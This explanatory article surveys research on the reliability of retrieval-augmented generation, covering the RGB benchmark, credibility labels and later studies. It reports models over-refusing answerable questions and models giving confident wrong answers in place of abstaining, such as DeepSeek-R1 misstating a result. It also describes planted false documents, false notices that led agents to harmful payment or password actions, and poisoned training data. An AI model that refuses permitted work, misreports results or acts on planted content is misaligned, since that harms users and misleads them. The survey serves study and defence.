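# Hongyu Lin and colleagues on the reliability of retrieval-augmented generation

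## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what the ISCAS group asked about it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model, which uses them to answer. On its own, a language model answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at the end of training, and where it has gaps the model often invents a fluent answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Fetched documents can supply newer or more specialised facts, but they can also supply wrong ones, which the model may repeat just as fluently.

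Hongyu Lin has studied that risk with colleagues at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, part of the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing. Three of their papers address it directly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, Jiawei Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a test called RGB and ran six models through it. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Ruotong Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to take account of a credibility rating attached to each document. In *Spiral of Silence*, Xiaoyang Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated a search index that fills up with text from language models. Lin's page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology, lists the credibility paper in the proceedings of EMNLP 2024 and the simulation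 among the long papers of ACL 2024.

Lin is a corresponding author of the RGB and *Spiral of Silence* papers and a co-author of the credibility paper, whose corresponding authors are Boxi Cao and Jia Zheng. Xianpei Han and Le Sun, of the same laboratory, co-wrote all three. RGB has four authors and the other two papers have eight each, so the conclusions are not Lin's alone.

The problem persisted after 2024. *CrEst* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate documents' credibility automatically, still calls the trustworthiness of what a model receives a "critical yet often overlooked assumption".

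### One question, from the index to the answer

Jiawei Chen and colleagues use the question "Who was awarded the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature?" as an example. The right answer is Annie Ernaux. Abdulrazak Gurnah had won the year before, and newspapers covered both awards in much the same words.

Before anyone asks a question, the system needs an index, a searchable store of documents. The index may cover the open web or only one company's files. If it has no report of the 2022 award, later steps can't retrieve one. They may also retrieve a page with the wrong name if the index contains it.

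The retriever then scores the documents against the question. BM25, an older method, gives higher scores to documents that share words with the question. A report on the 2021 prize contains "Nobel", "Prize", "Literature" and "awarded", and may lack only the year in the question. Dense retrievers turn the question and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Two reports on consecutive literature prizes are very similar in meaning. Either method may therefore rank the 2021 report near the top.

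Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the documents the retriever has returned. It can move the 2022 report above the 2021 one, but only if the retriever returned both. For RGB, Jiawei Chen and colleagues used Google's search interface for the first pass, which returned ten web pages per question. They cut the pages into chunks of at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and used a dense retriever to select the 30 chunks that best matched the question.

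Next the system assembles a prompt, the text that the model reads, from an instruction, the top documents and the question. Space is limited, and the RGB prompts hold five documents. If the 2022 report came sixth, the prompt would contain five other pages about the Nobel Prize in Literature, some of them naming a winner, and the model should decline to answer. The RGB instruction includes a warning that documents may contain noise or errors and a fixed sentence for declining.

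Finally the model writes its answer, and it can still fail with the 2022 report in front of it, by picking Gurnah's name from the page beside it. Pan and colleagues write the whole procedure as y = LM([x, D_x]), where x is the question, D_x the set of documents retrieved for it, and the square brackets mean that the system joins the two into one input. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues use a fuller formula:

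f(q, D, K) = G(p, q, R(q, D), K)

Here R is the retrieval step, which picks documents from the collection D for the question q. G is the generation step, which uses the prompt instruction p, the question, the retrieved documents and K, the knowledge already in the model. If K happens to include the laureate, the model can answer correctly even when the retrieved documents are useless, so a test of RAG has to separate the effect of the documents from the effect of K.

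### What can be wrong with a document

Jiawei Chen and colleagues define a noisy document as one that is on the topic but lacks the answer. The 2021 report fits this definition even though it contains no mistake. Whether a document is noisy depends on the question, so the same report would be ideal for someone asking about 2021. The noise ratio is the share of noisy documents among those in the prompt. If four of the five documents are reports on the wrong year, the ratio is 0.8.

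An outdated document contains information that used to be correct. If someone asks in November 2022 who the latest literature laureate is, the 2021 report gives Gurnah, which was the right answer until the previous month. Pan and colleagues see a particular danger in such documents. Models are trained on large amounts of older text, so an outdated page may match what a model has already learned, which can make the model more likely to favor that page.

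A counterfactual document gives a false answer in place of the correct one. Jiawei Chen and colleagues started with questions that a model could already answer, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. They then retrieved real pages and changed the answer by hand. A page that replaces the name of the winner, Abdulrazak Gurnah, with another still looks like ordinary news. The model has the true answer in memory and a false one in the prompt, and its response shows which one it followed.

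A document counts as machine-written because of its origin, and it may be accurate. In their simulation, Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues remove phrases that might reveal a machine author from the models' answers, then add the answers to the index as new documents that later searches can retrieve. If a model had answered the 2022 question with "Gurnah", its answer would become a false document in the index, although nobody had set out to forge one. Pan and colleagues use "flawed information" to mean noisy, outdated and incorrect text, which includes machine-written text only when it has one of those faults.

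### Scoring answers and searches

Exact match (EM) counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word. RGB uses the same rule but calls it accuracy. The rule is easy to apply and needs no human judge, but it can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "Annie Ernaux", the response "Ernaux" fails, while "Abdulrazak Gurnah won, ahead of Annie Ernaux" passes.

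Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues report Acc@5 and Acc@20 for the search itself. Acc@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k retrieved documents contains the correct answer. They drew 200 questions from each of their test sets, so an Acc@5 of 75% means that for 150 questions, at least one of the first five documents contained the answer. The score is the same whether one of those documents contains the answer or all five do. A page that only lists Ernaux among the favourites for an earlier prize would also count, because it contains her name.

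One score can change without the other. A model that learned the laureate's name in training can score on EM even when the search fails, and a model can also answer wrongly when the retrieved text contains the answer. In the simulation, retrieval scores fell over time while the answers stayed about as good as before.

### An earlier experiment with false texts

Before the three papers, Lin and several of the same colleagues had studied a simpler case, in which a model reads one false text and then answers questions. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 20 false statements for *A Drop of Ink Makes a Million Think*. Seven contradicted common sense ("Water itself is highly toxic"), eight were fake news ("North Korea wins FIFA World Cup"), two were fiction and three were mathematical errors ("Pi equals 3").

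ChatGPT wrote up each statement in four styles: a Twitter post, a web blog, a news report and a research paper. The researchers edited out any hint that the texts were invented. They then wrote nine questions per statement, 180 in all, which were direct, indirect or peripheral to the falsehood. For the claim that water is toxic, a direct question was "Is water poisonous?". An indirect question, which takes one step of reasoning, was whether people want to drink water when they are thirsty. A peripheral question, which takes several steps, was whether life started in water.

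The models were ChatGPT and Alpaca-LLaMA, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Each read one false text at a time in its prompt and then answered. Human judges marked the answers, with these results:

| Correct answers to | ChatGPT, without a false text | ChatGPT, with a false text | Alpaca-LLaMA, without a false text | Alpaca-LLaMA, with a false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 98.33% | 34.58% | 88.33% | 33.75% |
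| Indirect questions | 95.00% | 48.33% | 86.67% | 41.25% |
| Peripheral questions | 98.33% | 57.50% | 85.00% | 46.25% |

Accuracy fell most on questions about the falsehood itself, but ChatGPT lost about 41 percentage points even on peripheral questions. The marking was lenient in one respect, since a refusal, a request for more evidence or a remark that the text was wrong all counted as correct. But the prompt's instruction was to read the text and answer the question, so some wrong answers may come from models treating the task as a reading exercise and reporting what the text claimed. A RAG prompt has the same ambiguity, so the result is relevant to RAG whether the models were misled or only reporting the text.

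Both models' overall accuracy also fell as the style of the same falsehood changed from a tweet to a blog, a news report and then a research paper. The one exception was on peripheral questions, where Alpaca-LLaMA did better after a fake research paper than after fake news. Bian and colleagues call the overall decline authority bias, and suggest that training on instructions and human preferences made the models more likely to accept claims written in an authoritative style. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of style, because a fake paper is also much longer than a fake tweet and supplies invented evidence (the one on water cites the World Health Organization).

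The comparison closest to RAG was between putting false texts in a model's prompt and training the model on them. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca-LLaMA on the false texts with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training on 1,846 texts, divided into four sets by style, lowered average accuracy from 86.67% to 63.20%. A single false text in the prompt lowered it to 40.42%. A model trained only on clean data would therefore still be exposed to false texts that its retriever brought in. Jiawei Chen and colleagues cite the experiment to support the point that incorrect information in the prompt can mislead a model.

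By October 2023, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) had revised the paper and retitled it *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*. The revision added a third model, Vicuna, and experiments on opinions and on emotional social media posts. When the researchers varied what they told the models about an opinion's author, such as whether a policy adviser or a language model had written it, or how many Twitter followers the author had, the models' responses hardly changed. This complicates the finding that authoritative-sounding writing swayed the models in the experiment on false statements. Pan and colleagues later had a similar difficulty when they gave credibility labels to models that had not been trained to use them.

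Newer models have long since replaced all three, and the percentages describe 2023 models. The group's later work dealt with the same problem, models' over-reliance on the text in their prompts.

### A benchmark, a training experiment and a simulation

RGB tests models under conditions that the researchers set. They can ask a model the same question with one noisy document in five and then with four in five, and compare the scores. This lets them compare models and see where each one starts to fail. The scores don't measure how often a real search engine returns four useless documents out of five.

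Pan and colleagues test a remedy, which is to train models to use credibility labels. They compare these models with others on the same questions and documents, so a gain is evidence that the training helps, but only where the labels are sound. In their benchmark, the labels are based on a document's relevance, its date and the reliability of its source. Anyone running a real system would have to obtain equally good labels. *CrEst* addresses this need by estimating credibility from how far the retrieved documents agree with one another.

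The simulation follows a process that would take years to observe on the live web. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues start with a collection of human-written text, add the models' answers, search again, and repeat this for ten rounds with the same retriever and prompt. In the main runs, the models also stay the same, and nobody adds new human-written pages or filters the index. These conditions let the researchers see which way the system drifts and work out why. Conditions on the real web may differ, and the researchers write that the outcome they describe is "not predetermined".

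## The RGB benchmark: noise, refusal, combining documents and false facts

To test how models use documents, Jiawei Chen and colleagues based their questions on recent news, so that the models of 2023 could not answer them from memory. They used ChatGPT to extract an event from each article and generate a question about it with the answer. They checked the answers by hand and dropped questions whose answers were hard to find with a search engine. They then sorted the text chunks from their Google searches into those that contained the answer and noisy ones that did not.

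RGB uses 600 base questions to test both noise and refusal. Another 200 questions test whether a model can combine documents, and 200 more test its response to false facts. Half of each set is in English and half in Chinese, so a noise score in one language is based on 300 questions, and a score on either smaller set is based on 100. The researchers tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and five open models with six or seven billion parameters: ChatGLM-6B, ChatGLM2-6B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen-7B-Chat and BELLE-7B.

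All four tests used the same instruction. The model was to answer if the documents contained the answer, and otherwise to write "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." If some documents conflicted with the facts, it was to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents." and then give the correct answer. A program could therefore count refusals and detected errors by searching for these two sentences.

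### Noisy documents

Accuracy fell as the noise ratio rose, slowly at first and then steeply:

| Accuracy (%) at a noise ratio of | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 96.33 | 94.67 | 94.00 | 90.00 | 76.00 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 95.67 | 94.67 | 91.00 | 87.67 | 70.67 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, English | 94.33 | 91.67 | 91.00 | 87.67 | 73.67 |
| ChatGLM2-6B, English | 91.33 | 89.67 | 83.00 | 77.33 | 57.33 |

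In English, ChatGPT lost about 6 points as the noise ratio rose from 0 to 0.6, and another 14 points from 0.6 to 0.8, when the number of documents containing the answer dropped from two to one. The prompt always holds five documents, so each noisy document replaces a useful one. The scores therefore mix two effects: distraction by the noisy text and having fewer documents that state the answer. Testing the model with one useful document and no noisy ones would have separated these effects.

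Jiawei Chen and colleagues read through wrong answers and found three common causes, which they illustrated with responses from ChatGLM2-6B. The first was that the words matching the question were sometimes far from the answer in a document. One article named the 2022 Qatar Open at the start and only much later said that Iga Swiatek had beaten Anett Kontaveit in the final. The model instead named Ons Jabeur, whom Swiatek had beaten at the US Open, according to another document. The second cause was speculation in the documents. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, the model gave "Apple Reality Pro", a name from predictions before the launch, although another document had the real name, Vision Pro. The third cause was confusion between similar concepts. Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022 was $18.76 billion, but the model gave $16.86 billion, the revenue from cars alone.

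### Refusing to answer

In the refusal test, all five documents were noisy. ChatGPT wrote the required refusal sentence in 24.67% of the English cases and 5.33% of the Chinese ones. Since models often refused in other words, the researchers also had ChatGPT judge whether each response amounted to a refusal. By that measure, ChatGPT's rates rose to 45% in English and 43.33% in Chinese, the highest of any model in each language. BELLE-7B had the lowest rate in Chinese, at 13.67%.

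The gap between the two counts matters to a developer who wants a refusal to trigger a second search, because software that looks for the fixed sentence would miss most of ChatGPT's refusals in Chinese. The higher figures are also open to doubt, because ChatGPT graded its own responses as well as those of competing models.

The wrong answers resembled those in the noise test. Asked who would direct the film *Irredeemable*, ChatGLM2-6B named Adam McKay, because a document said that the studio had attached him to the project. The correct answer was Jeymes Samuel. Asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, it answered Germany, based on a document about the 2018 Games. The correct answer was Norway. Jiawei Chen and colleagues argue that retrieval makes it harder for a model to refuse, because the prompt is full of material that looks relevant.

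### Combining documents

The researchers made the questions for the test of combining documents by broadening existing ones. "Who won the MVP of Super Bowl 2023?" became a question about the most valuable players of both 2022 and 2023, whose names may be in different documents. Without noise, Vicuna-7B scored highest in English, with 60%, and Qwen-7B-Chat scored highest in Chinese, with 67%. At a noise ratio of 0.4, the top scores were 43% in English and 55% in Chinese.

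ChatGPT scored 55% on two-part questions in English without noise, compared with 96.33% on single questions. If the two halves were independent and each as easy as a single question, it should have got both right about 93% of the time (0.9633 squared). Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from handling two questions at once. Jiawei Chen and colleagues suggest that the documents for one half act as noise for the other.

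Their analysis of ChatGLM2-6B's errors supports this. About 38% were the kinds found in the noise test. In 28%, the model gave one answer for both halves of the question, as when it put France and Germany in the same group at the 2022 World Cup. In another 28%, it ignored one half and, for example, named only the 2022 Super Bowl player. In the remaining 6%, it matched an answer to the wrong half, as when it named *CODA*, the 2022 Best Picture winner, as the 2023 winner. The researchers write that breaking the question into steps might help but would slow the response.

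### False facts

The last test uses counterfactual documents. ChatGPT generated the questions from its internal knowledge, and the researchers verified its answers. They included a model only if it answered more than 70% of the questions correctly without documents. Only two models qualified, ChatGPT in both languages and Qwen-7B-Chat in Chinese. Two models are a narrow basis for a conclusion about language models in general, and drawing the questions from ChatGPT's knowledge favoured ChatGPT in the selection.

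| | Correct without documents | Correct with false documents | Errors detected, judged by ChatGPT | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 7% | 57.14% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 3% | 33.33% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 4% | 25.00% |

Accuracy collapsed despite the warning in the instruction, and the models detected few of the errors. Bian and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they gave ChatGPT a single false text.

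The correction rates are less encouraging than they look, because they appear to be shares of the few errors detected. Each set has 100 questions, so a detection rate of 7% means seven cases, and a correction rate of 57.14% matches four out of seven. The other two correction rates fit one out of three and one out of four. According to the instructions for the benchmark's code, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a single script produces both the detection rate and the correction rate. This is consistent with the reading, but the instructions do not state the denominator. If this reading is right, ChatGPT detected and corrected the error in four English cases out of 100.

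It is also debatable whether following the false documents was a mistake. Jiawei Chen and colleagues concede that RAG is "not designed to automatically address factual errors within a given context". Developers add retrieval because they assume the model's knowledge is missing or outdated. A good model takes unfamiliar names from the documents on the base questions, but has to reject them in favour of the names it remembers on the false-facts questions. A document that contradicts the model's memory may be falsified or may report something that changed after training, but RGB's false-facts test includes only falsified ones. A model that always preferred its memory would therefore do well on the test, even though it would be useless for questions about recent news.

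The researchers answer that the problem matters in practice because the internet is full of fake news. That justifies testing for it, but a fair test would pair each false document with a true one that updates what the model knows, and score the model's responses to both.

### How the benchmark has aged

The questions were new in 2023. Models trained since then have probably seen the news behind them, and perhaps the benchmark itself, which is public. This can raise scores on the noise test, where a model can answer from memory, and lower them on the refusal test, where giving a remembered answer counts as a failure.

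Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, give a formula for how a fixed test loses its value. Let n be the number of questions and ε the error one is prepared to accept in a score. Let Δ be the drift, meaning the largest gap that has opened between the ability one wants to measure and what the original questions measure. As long as Δ is smaller than ε, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most

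2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

For RGB's 300 English base questions and an acceptable error of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 0.5% with no drift and about 45% with a drift of 5 points. With a drift of 10 points, it provides no guarantee. Muhamed and colleagues therefore generate new test cases for every evaluation.

RGB's original data also contained errors. In March 2024, its maintainers released refined versions of the two base files. According to the code page, they removed wrongly sorted documents, added some that contained the answer and corrected inaccurate reference answers. The published scores come from the earlier files, so a model might have been marked down for not refusing when it had answered correctly from a document wrongly filed as noisy.

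Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, ran the benchmark on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Noise no longer lowered accuracy. The model scored 82% on combining documents without noise, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. With false documents, it answered 71% of questions correctly and detected 77% of the errors, compared with 9% and 7% for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figures were probably carried over from 2023, since most match the earlier results to the decimal. Amamou and colleagues attribute the gains to the newer model's greater knowledge, so it is unclear how much comes from reading the documents better and how much from already knowing the old news in them.

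They also turned the retrieved documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, and gave the model the graph instead. On the false-facts questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0% with a prompt that restricted it to external information and 35.35% with one that also let it use its own knowledge. The prompts differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the problem with RGB's test, which is that a model told to rely on documents will repeat their errors.

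Refusal had improved least. No combination of model, prompt and graph reached a refusal rate of 50%, and the best was 42.66%.

### Refusal in later tests

Using larger models did not by itself solve the problem. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2024) sorted cases by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when it was, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not.

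*RefusalBench* tests more than 30 models and covers more kinds of defect than RGB. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the text, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. The model had to refuse and give the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. ChatGPT scored a similar 45% on RGB, but RGB required only a refusal, so RefusalBench is considerably harder.

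A model can also refuse too often. On the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, found a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 4, which scored high on refusal but had the strongest tendency to decline answerable questions. RGB does not measure unnecessary refusals separately, and its noise test counts them as wrong answers.

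Letting a model run its own searches can make it less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on answerable questions and on similar ones with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More reasoning did not help, with o4-mini declining in 46.6% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 45.4% at its highest. Models declined more often when the search results indicated that there was no answer.

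*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) is the most useful comparison with RGB because it tests both missing and false evidence on the same questions. Setiawan gave three small models, about the size of RGB's open ones, different sets of five passages for each question. When none of the passages contained the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain if information was lacking, they answered at most 1% of the questions. RGB's small models did far worse, but Setiawan made the task easier by requiring each response to include a field for "answer" or "abstain".

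Setiawan then replaced one of the five passages with a false one. In a passage on who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", for instance, Setiawan changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. With the same prompt, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan attributes this to the models checking whether the passages contain enough information to answer, which a false passage does. Asking the models to reason step by step first lowered the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%. Comparing each answer with what the model said without any passages lowered it to 13.3%, but also reduced the share answered when all the passages were good from 79.3% to 33.4%.

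### False documents in later tests

Larger models resist false documents better, but unevenly. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions with reference articles, some of which they had corrupted. The prompt contained no warning about this. With clean articles, every model scored above 98%. When the articles stated a wrong answer in the same authoritative tone, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 75%, DeepSeek R1 to 50% and Qwen3-32B to 30%, where guessing would give 25%.

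Knowing more did not protect a model from false articles. Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% without any articles and Opus 4.6 scored 78.6%, but Qwen's score fell far more when it was given false ones. Scores also depended on whether correct articles were available. When clean and corrupted versions were in the same index, about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupted, but Opus 4.6 still scored 95.0%.

Yang and colleagues also report that irrelevant filler lowered the models' scores by 5 points or less on average. This does not conflict with RGB's results on noise, because the filler articles were not noisy in RGB's sense. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without articles but about 96% with the milder filler, which it could hardly have done unless the filler still revealed the answers.

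RGB treats detecting an error as the first step towards resisting it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that in *Beyond Belief*. They showed five models 196 false notices, such as requests for a payment or a password, and asked them to rate each one's credibility. A user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools. Even after rating a notice as untrustworthy, the models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

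A warning helped four of the five models but also made some of them less useful. It reduced the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its completion of matching legitimate requests from 89% to 48%. Kanaan and colleagues paired every false notice with a genuine one, which let them measure this loss of usefulness, something RGB's false-facts test cannot do.

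False text can also reach a model through its training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capitals and found that a model could answer a direct question correctly but still make a wrong decision based on the same fact. RGB scores only direct answers, so it does not test such decisions.

### Training models to refuse

Lin, Han and Sun returned to refusal in work with researchers at Tencent that involves no documents. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that keep trying to solve problems beyond their ability and end with a wrong answer that looks plausible. Its main test is a number puzzle called Countdown. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It produced an expression equal to 0.6 but gave the result as 0.3.

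Reinforcement learning for reasoning typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing because a guess can never score worse than a refusal. Guan and colleagues changed the rewards to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of success is p, the average reward for an attempt is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below one half.

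The new rewards were not enough for Qwen3-8B, the smaller of their two models, because it refused so rarely during training that it hardly ever received the reward for refusing. So the researchers took its failed attempts and replaced the final answer with a refusal and a short summary of what the model had tried. They added these edited attempts to the training data with a reward of 0, alongside the originals, which had a reward of −1.

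They measured the share of unsolved puzzles on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The full method lowered this share from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B, and both models solved slightly more puzzles than before. On Sudoku, which was not part of the training, the share fell from 89.4% to 43.0% for the 8B model and from 80.5% to 36.0% for the 14B model, but the larger model's Sudoku accuracy dropped by about 6 points. Fine-tuning on examples of correct solutions and valid refusals, a simpler method, worked well on Countdown but made both models refuse more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solve none.

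Guan and colleagues chose puzzles that require no outside knowledge and left question answering to future work. Refusing in RAG is a different skill, since the model has to judge the documents as well as itself. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) applies a related idea to RAG. It attributes unsupported answers to training that rewards answering and never penalises an answer without evidence. It instead trains a model on several versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting or no supporting documents. Across four datasets, models trained this way declined when retrieval had missed the answer, with no measurable loss of accuracy when retrieval had found it.

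That method does not extend to partly relevant documents, which caused many of the errors on RGB. *CLADE* (2026) examines one such case, where a page names the family or genus that an answer belongs to but not the answer itself, and tests how this leads a model to guess instead of abstaining.

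## Training models to weigh documents by credibility

A model that can refuse still has to choose between documents when they disagree. Pan and colleagues argue that a model's own knowledge is a poor guide to which document deserves trust, so they supply the judgement from outside. In their method, credibility-aware generation (CAG), the system rates each retrieved document before the model reads it. The formula for plain RAG, y = LM([x, D_x]), becomes

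y = LM([x, {[c_i, d_i]}])

where c_i is the credibility label of document d_i. The label is ordinary text, such as "High credibility of text:", in front of the document, so the method works with any language model.

### How the training works

Pan and colleagues concluded from their tests that existing models made little use of such labels, so they built training data to teach models to use them. They took questions and documents from seven public datasets covering general knowledge, news, biomedicine and chat. A retriever called SPLADE scored how well each document or sentence matched its question, and they sorted the scores into high, medium and low. A finer scale from 0 to 9 lowered 12 of the 16 test scores they compared in untrained models.

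GPT-3.5 then took each question, its labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that led to the answer and took the labels into account. Because it already had the answer, it did not need to be good at weighing documents. These explanations replaced the original short answers in the training data.

The last step was to fine-tune LLaMA-2 (in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B on this material. Training minimises

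L = −Σ log p(y_t | [x, {[c_i, d_i]}], y_<t)

where y_t is the next token of the explanation and y_<t is everything before it. In other words, the model learns to predict the explanation from the question and the labelled documents. All the training labels stood for relevance. Tests with labels for age or source therefore show whether the skill carries over.

### The labelling rule

For the test documents, Pan and colleagues combined three ratings. R is relevance and S is the reliability of the source, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the time between the document's publication and the question:

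Cred = min(max(R − floor(T/threshold), 1), S)

The floor function rounds down, so a document loses one level for every full threshold period that has passed. A language model sets each question's threshold by estimating how long news on the subject stays current, from one week to six months.

For example, a highly relevant article (R = 3) from a reliable source (S = 3) gets a low label (1) if it is five weeks old and the threshold is two weeks. Five divided by two rounds down to 2, 3 − 2 leaves 1, and the lower of 1 and 3 is 1. If the article were three weeks old, the label would be medium.

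Taking the lower value means a good source cannot make up for poor relevance. A fake article with S = 1 gets a low label, however relevant it is.

### Results in three settings

The benchmark's first setting is open-domain question answering, with five existing datasets that include RGB, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require facts from several documents, and 80% to 90% of their documents are distractors. The second setting is EvolvingTempQA, a set of 321 time-sensitive questions, each with three relevant documents and four that are outdated or irrelevant.

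The third is NewsPollutedQA, a set of 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. Each question comes with a genuine article and fake ones that the models GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote to support a wrong option. There are four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | RGB, 80% noisy | EvolvingTempQA | News quiz, 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
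| ChatGPT, documents only | 33.4 | 19.4 | 77.3 | 57.9 | 23.1 |
| ChatGPT, with labels | 42.2 | 18.2 | 80.7 | 67.3 | 40.8 |
| ChatGPT, with labels and a reasoning prompt | 46.0 | 26.2 | 88.3 | 80.6 | 45.0 |
| CAG-7B | 50.9 | 34.0 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 44.2 |
| CAG-13B | 51.4 | 40.8 | 91.7 | 82.9 | 48.3 |
| CAG-Mistral-7B | 50.2 | 38.4 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 61.3 |

The trained models did well even in the settings with outdated and fake news, so the skill carried over from relevance to age and source. HotpotQA is a less independent test, because the training data included other questions from the same dataset. On MuSiQue, which was not in the training data, CAG-7B scored about twice the 16.0% that plain LLaMA-2-7B got.

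How much of the gain comes from the labels is less clear. Pan and colleagues also trained a control model on the same data without labels, and it scored 32.4% on HotpotQA. But the control learned from the original short answers rather than explanations, so the labels are not the only difference between it and CAG-7B. Reasoning in writing clearly helps by itself. Prompting ChatGPT to analyse the documents and their credibility closed much of its gap with CAG-7B and put it slightly ahead on the quiz.

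The scoring also favours the trained models, because exact match only requires a response to contain the reference answer, and a longer response is more likely to do so. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, CAG-7B's answers averaged 94 words and those of ChatGPT with labels about 30. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave CAG-7B HotpotQA questions with a false document added to each, and it scored only 5.8% on their version of exact match. They attribute the low score to its long explanations, which suggests that their scoring was stricter.

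### What the fake-news quiz measures

The fake articles have low credibility labels because the researchers knew they were fake. The quiz therefore tests whether a model follows correct labels, not whether it can detect falsehoods.

To answer correctly, a model sometimes has to make an inference as well as follow the credibility labels. One question asks which Republican candidate left the 2024 presidential race "last weekend". Three texts labeled as low credibility are about Nikki Haley. The genuine article, labeled as high credibility, reports that "the former vice president" suspended his bid, so the model has to infer that this is Mike Pence.

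The main results include only the hardest version, with 75% fake articles. An appendix gives the others:

| News quiz, exact match (%) | 50% fake | 67% fake | 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, documents only | 34.0 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| ChatGPT, with labels | 60.4 | 58.8 | 40.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, with labels | 28.8 | 29.4 | 27.9 |
| CAG-7B | 47.3 | 46.5 | 44.2 |
| CAG-13B | 52.9 | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| CAG-Mistral-7B | 67.9 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

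When 67% of the articles were fake, labels raised ChatGPT's score from 25.0% to 58.8%, and it beat both CAG-7B and CAG-13B in the two easier versions. Pan and colleagues write that even ChatGPT shows "limited sensitivity to credibility", but that description fits Vicuna-7B much better, since labels added at most 5 points to its score. The benefit of training for the LLaMA models was steadier scores, which fell only slightly when a third fake article was added to the other two, while ChatGPT's fell by 18 points.

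Models still differ widely in how they use such information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the track records and measured how much the models' choices shifted. Eight models could identify the more reliable source at least 98% of the time. But the swap shifted the choices of Qwen3.8-27B by 0 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 6.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 33 and GPT-6 Sol by 100. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than chance, so it makes sense to follow the other one every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

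Prompting can also get a model to use the information it has about its sources. Zhang and colleagues restated the evidence in the prompt, organised it by source and added a rule for weighing it. This raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 64, but barely changed it on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

### Labelling or discarding

A simpler approach would be to discard every document with a low credibility label. Pan and colleagues object that the labels are imprecise, so this would lose useful documents. In support, they show that CAG-7B, given all the documents, outscored models not trained to weigh credibility that were given only the remaining documents, on all seven datasets.

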